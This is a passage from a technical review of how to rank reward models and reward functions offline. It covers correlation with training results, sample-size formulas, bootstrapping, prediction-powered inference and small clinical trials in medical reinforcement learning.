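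The result from human votes is also fragile. Frick and colleagues chose nine reward models that already did well on an older benchmark, which makes the test demanding. The trained models' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, with 95% intervals of about 10 points either way. Four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained model's 1178. In the published scores, accuracy over all prompts correlates at 0.71 with the Arena scores. But two related reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, have the two highest values on both measures, and the correlation among the other seven is only 0.28.

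Accuracy also doesn't measure how much a reward model's scores vary between a policy's answers to the same prompt. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, that training depends on this variation too. Suppose one reward model scores a good answer 1 and a bad answer 0, while another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both rank the answers correctly, but the second provides a signal one-hundredth as strong unless the training procedure rescales it. A policy may therefore improve faster with a less accurate reward model whose scores are further apart.

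Offline scores predict results even less well when reward models have to match individual users' preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of three benchmarks had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. The same rankings scored 0.92 and 0.93 on NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of the list, so the choice of measure can make weak agreement look excellent. The reported correlations are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, too few for even a correlation of 0.8 to be statistically significant.

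### What the more predictive scores have in common

Scores that judge individual answers were more predictive. Frick and colleagues also tried scores that measure how closely a reward model's ranking of 20 language models matches people's ranking, but these had almost no correlation with the results of training. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranked the 20 models almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. But it agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes, the lowest of the nine reward models, and training on it made the language model slightly worse. Errors on single answers average out in a ranking of whole models, but they still affect DPO because it learns from each comparison separately.

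Offline scores are also more predictive when the reward is tested on the kind of behaviour it will have to judge. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by their true reward and built test sets from different parts of the range. Comparisons between middling and poor answers best predicted results for best-of-N, while comparisons between very good and middling answers best predicted results for PPO, presumably because training pushes the policy towards answers near the top. In *Robo-ValueRL*, the estimators were almost equally good at putting the stages of a task in order but differed more in how they responded to a robot's mistakes. Luo and colleagues' check on wrong-object failures applies the same principle by comparing those failures with the attempts they would replace.

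The choice of test prompts also matters, though less consistently. Accuracy on coding questions correlated at 0.72 with best-of-N results on coding but only 0.24 with results on mathematics. Under PPO, matching the subject did not reliably help, and accuracy on mathematics correlated at only 0.15 with results on mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during training. Rewriting the test prompts steadily weakened the PPO correlation, even when the meaning stayed the same.

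Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy may be misleading if the benchmark's answers differ greatly from those the policy writes. Evidence for using the policy's own answers is mixed. When Wen and colleagues used them, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. The quality of the answers mattered more than which model had written them. Collecting more answers per prompt also helped, even when the total number of answers or the labelling budget stayed the same.

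A reward model's accuracy in its weakest area may predict the results of training better than its average accuracy. Frick and colleagues divided the human votes into categories such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts. When they summarised each reward model by its lower category scores, the correlation between accuracy and the results of training reached 0.80. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. But they had only nine reward models and tried many combinations of score and category, so some combination was likely to show a high correlation by chance.

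The highest correlation comes from a score that checks a reward model's reasoning as well as its choice. Generative reward models write a rationale before they choose an answer, and they can choose correctly for a bad reason, such as preferring the longer answer. *R-Align* (2026) reports that plain accuracy predicted the results of training only weakly, while a score that also checked the rationale had a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark. The idea is sound, because a bad reason that happens to work on the test may fail on the answers produced in training. But *R-Align* both proposed the score and reported its success, so the score still needs to be tested on new reward models, a test that the best of Smolyanskiy and Shock's 108 statistics failed.

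## How many true outcomes are needed to rank reward functions

Every offline score is an estimate from a limited number of patients, attempts or answers, so the ranking might change with a different sample. In medR's sepsis ablation, for example, the full version had a survival score of 0.68 and the version without feature selection had 0.61. That gap could be due to chance if the scores come from too few patients.

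### Telling two correlations apart

The sampling error of a correlation depends on the correlation itself, which makes two of them awkward to compare. Fisher's transformation removes this dependence:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

With n patients, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the value of r. Suppose we score two candidates on separate groups of n patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, we need

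$$n = 3 + \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(z_1-z_2)^2}$$

For 0.68 and 0.61, the values of z are 0.829 and 0.709, so each candidate needs about 1,090 patients. In medR's dialysis task, removing the potential lowered the survival score from 0.60 to 0.54. For that difference, each candidate needs about 1,985 patients, more than the 857 in the whole dialysis dataset.

Scoring both candidates on the same patients reduces these numbers because the two scores then share much of their error. If the sample happens to include several frail patients who died despite excellent care, both correlations fall. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, gives a formula by Dunn and Clark for this case. The 2 in the equation above becomes 2(1 − c), where

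$$c = \frac{r_{12}(1-r_1^2-r_2^2) - \tfrac12 r_1 r_2(1-r_1^2-r_2^2-r_{12}^2)}{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the candidates' correlations with the outcome, and r₁₂ is the correlation between their returns. We need fewer patients when the returns are more highly correlated.

| Design | Patients needed for 0.68 against 0.61 | Patients needed for 0.60 against 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate patients, per candidate | 1,090 | 1,985 |
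| Same patients, r₁₂ = 0.5 | 767 | 1,293 |
| Same patients, r₁₂ = 0.7 | 500 | 819 |
| Same patients, r₁₂ = 0.9 | 180 | 287 |

Xu and colleagues had about 750 sepsis patients for testing rewards, which is enough if the two versions' returns correlate at 0.5 or a little more. That seems likely for two rewards built on the same template. Their sample of about 86 dialysis patients would be enough only if the returns correlated at about 0.97.

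Researchers often test each correlation against zero instead of testing whether the correlations differ from each other. García‐Pérez shows why that fails. With 120 observations, a correlation of 0.180 differs significantly from zero and one of 0.179 does not, but nobody would conclude that the two differ from each other. The free software *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) runs the correct tests.

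When the outcome is death, the total number of patients can also be misleading. The variance of an AUROC is roughly proportional to 1/deaths + 1/survivors. If the data include 100 deaths, increasing the number of survivors from 100 to 900 reduces the standard error by only about a quarter.

### Bootstrapping the difference

The formulas above assume that returns and outcomes are roughly normally distributed, which survival plainly is not. García‐Pérez simulated ten tests for comparing correlations on the same patients. Five had unreliable error rates even with normal data, and none of the other five was robust to every kind of non-normal data in the study. A bootstrap avoids the assumption:

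1. Draw patients at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the test set.
2. Compute both candidates' scores on this sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range of score differences across resamples excludes zero, the data support a ranking. Both reward functions must be scored on the same drawn patients so that their shared errors cancel out. Each draw must also include a patient's whole stay, because the hours within one stay are not independent. The method is still unreliable with very few deaths, since every resample reuses the same few.

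With more than two candidates, we can also count how often each one ranks first, or in the top three if we plan to test three further. Yang and colleagues rank policies in a similar way.

### Picking the best of many

The highest-scoring reward function is usually both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over to new patients. Suppose 20 reward functions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The largest of the 20 errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the top score is too high by about 0.056 on average, which is nearly as large as the gaps in medR's ablation.

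The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.035 for five to 0.075 for 100, but in direct proportion to the standard error. For a correlation near 0.6, getting a standard error of 0.03 takes about 450 patients. With 86 patients, the standard error is about 0.07, and the best of 20 candidates would be inflated by 0.13. Scoring the candidates on the same patients also reduces the inflation, because their errors are then correlated. If that correlation is 0.8, the inflation in the first example falls from 0.056 to 0.025.

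The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of patients and score it again on another, as Xu and colleagues did. This corrects the winner's score but does not improve the choice. Suppose the candidates' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The winner will then lead the average candidate by about 0.08 on the first set and 0.04 on the second, while the candidate with the highest true score leads by 0.056. The second set gives a fair score only once, because a researcher who sees a disappointing result and picks another candidate has used that set for selection. Searching through many statistics carries the same risk, as Smolyanskiy and Shock found when their best predictor of world-model performance failed on new training runs.

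Selecting with a Pareto frontier spreads the inflation over several scores. With three scores and independent errors, about seven of 20 equally good candidates would be on the frontier by chance, since one high score can be enough to keep a candidate there. The ideal point combines the highest observed value of each score, so it is too high by 0.056 on every score. The candidate closest to it has to do fairly well on all three, so each of its scores is inflated by only about 0.03. Bootstrapping the entire procedure, including the frontier and the final choice, would show how often the same candidate wins.

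### Combining a few true labels with many surrogates

More patients don't help if nobody has judged their care. Clinicians might have time to review 200 pairs of hospital stays and judge which patient in each pair received better care, while a language model could label 10,000 pairs. The model's labels may be biased, but they still contain useful information.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Their estimate of an average outcome is

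$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average prediction f over the N cases without true labels. The second is the average gap between the true label Y and the prediction in the n cases that have both, and it corrects the bias. The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

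where the two variances are those of the gaps and the predictions. If the predictions are good, the gaps vary much less than the labels do, and the interval is narrower than one from the true labels alone.

Rewards A and B can be compared by scoring each pair of stays 1 if only A agrees with the label, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is A's lead in accuracy. Suppose A and B order 30% of the pairs differently, and A leads by 0.08 on the 10,000 pairs with the language model's labels. On the 200 pairs with both kinds of label, A leads by 0.07 with the model's labels but by only 0.03 with the clinicians' labels. The correction is 0.03 − 0.07 = −0.04, so the estimated lead is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04.

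| Labels used | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians only | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Language model only | 0.08 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Both | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.09 |

These intervals assume that the clinicians and the language model disagree on a tenth of the pairs that A and B order differently, and that no stay appears in more than one pair. The model's interval is narrow only because it leaves out the model's bias. The combined estimate is about as precise as one from 480 clinician labels, which is still too few to rank A and B in this case.

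Poor predictions can make the combined interval wider than the interval from the clinicians' labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the predictions by a weight λ estimated from the data. The best weight here is 0.79, which makes the 200 labels as informative as about 540. But estimating the weight uses some of the information in the data. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the method beats the true labels alone only above a minimum sample size, and always does worse if predictions and labels are uncorrelated.

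*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that, when predictions are plentiful, they reduce the number of true labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between prediction and label. The reduction is about 64% at a correlation of 0.8 and 25% at 0.5. When comparing two candidates, the relevant correlation is between the predicted and true differences between them, so a surrogate that predicts outcomes well may still reduce the number of labels very little if it can't identify which candidate is right.

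*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) turns this into a score for automatic metrics in machine translation. The score is the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences for each pair of translation systems, averaged over all pairs. A result of 0.4 means the metric saves about 40% of the human labels. This is a useful way to judge a surrogate such as an organ-failure score, because the surrogate doesn't have to replace the true outcome.

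The stays that clinicians review must be drawn at random from the same population as the rest. If they review only stays with detailed notes, the correction may be wrong for the others. The predictor also must not be trained on the labels used to correct it. When there are too few labels to set some aside for training, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses all of them for both purposes by splitting the data into parts and correcting on each part with a predictor trained on the others. None of these methods helps when the outcome is death and the records are complete, because every stay already has a label and the problem is that too few patients died.

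### Which trajectories to label

If two rewards order a pair of stays the same way, labelling that pair can't show which reward is better. In the example, this was true of 70% of the clinicians' 200 labels. If the clinicians instead label 200 pairs chosen at random from those that A and B order differently, the standard error falls from 0.025 to about 0.015. An estimated lead of 0.04 would then have an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.07, which excludes zero and would settle the ranking.

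*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examines the related problem of where to collect rewards to train a good policy. The learner sees rewards in only a limited number of states, treats the missing ones as zero, and learns from recorded data. No simple rule for choosing the states worked best in every environment. In a maze of two rooms joined by a narrow passage, the recorded data rarely included the passage. With 30% of states labelled, choosing them at random gave an average return of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for favouring the most visited states. In a grid beside a cliff, with 10% of states labelled, favouring the states that the newly trained policy visited gave a return of −392, compared with −1,262 for favouring the states most common in the data.

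The best sets of labels covered states along the best route, nearby states from which the agent could recover after a mistake and, even when only a few states could be labeled, states with penalties. In hospital data, this suggests reviewing some dangerous and unusual stays early instead of sampling only typical ones. Choosing labels by trial, one state at a time, came close to the best possible set in many cases, but choosing 25 of 50 states this way requires training and testing 950 policies.

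Labelling can resolve questions that the existing records don't, such as whether a patient who survived was undertreated, but it cannot show what happens when a policy takes an action that no clinician took.

### Trying out a few policies

Collecting new true outcomes requires running the policies. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) starts from off-policy estimates and corrects them with a limited number of real trials. Suppose the off-policy estimate for a policy is 80, with a standard error of 10, and four trials average 60. If single trials have a standard deviation of 20, the average of four also has a standard error of 10, so the two sources get equal weight and the combined estimate is 70.

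The method then adjusts its estimates for the other policies according to how similarly they act in recorded states, assuming that policies that act alike earn similar returns. Next, it runs the policy whose estimate plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest. It may therefore try a policy because the estimate is high or because little is known about the policy.

In simulated robot manipulation with 200 candidate policies, fewer than 100 trials cut the regret from off-policy evaluation by more than half. Testing policies evenly without off-policy estimates did worse than relying on those estimates alone. On a physical robot that stacked objects, the off-policy ranking was already very good, but the method improved on it within 200 evaluations. However, starting with some poor off-policy estimates made the method perform worse than starting with none. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement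 Learning* (2026) extends the method to policies that keep learning during the trials, by forecasting each policy's future value and training the one with the highest optimistic forecast.

To rank reward functions this way, one would train a policy on each and score every trial on the true outcome, since returns under different rewards are not comparable. If two rewards produced nearly identical policies, almost all the evidence about one would apply to the other, and there would be little reason to separate them. The trials would show how each policy behaves, including in situations missing from the records. But Konyushkova and colleagues assume that a safety controller stops dangerous behaviour, and an optimistic rule, which deliberately tries policies whose value is uncertain, is hard to justify with patients.

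### Short trials and soft surrogates

Clinical trials can limit the risk by exposing a few patients to a new policy for a short time. The difficulty is then to predict the long-term outcome. Nam and colleagues train a model f on historical patients to predict the full return G from the first h steps of treatment, τ. They run the new policy for h steps on M new patients and estimate its value as

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{new}} f(\tau) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{historical}} w(\tau)\,\big(G - f(\tau)\big)$$

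The weight w is how likely a patient's early course is under the new policy relative to the old one. As in prediction-powered inference, the second term corrects the prediction model. But here the N true outcomes come from patients under the old policy, so the correction is valid only if patients with the same early course have the same prospects under both policies, an assumption called soft surrogacy. The early courses that the new policy produces must also occur among the historical patients.

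The new policy may use treatments absent from the records, a case that off-policy evaluation cannot handle. In the sepsis simulation, the old policy used only antibiotics and ventilation, and the new one could add vasopressors. Nam and colleagues used 5,000 historical patients and 500 new ones. After two of the 20 steps, their estimates had errors of 0.03 to 0.04, while the true difference between the policies was 0.17. Following all 500 patients to the end gave an error of 0.02.

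The HIV results are weaker. After 20 of 200 steps, the errors were 51 to 67, about as large as the true difference of 68. Nam and colleagues label all these figures mean squared errors, but they look like errors in the units of the return. For example, one method that extrapolated early rewards has a reported error of 404, which is about what it would be in those units if the method had predicted nearly zero, since the new policy's true value is 405. The significance tests also treat predicted returns as if they were observed, so their p-values, which are below one in a million, don't account for errors in the prediction model.

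No amount of recorded data can settle whether a new policy causes better early results or merely treats healthier patients, but a short trial that assigns patients to policies at random can. Such a trial can also reveal common harms before many patients are exposed. If none of the first 50 patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate is probably below 6%, and the next stage can include more patients or last longer. Detecting a difference in survival takes far more patients, about 1,500 in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 21% to 17% with 80% power. Small stages can therefore rule out a dangerous reward function but cannot rank two reasonable ones by their effect on survival.
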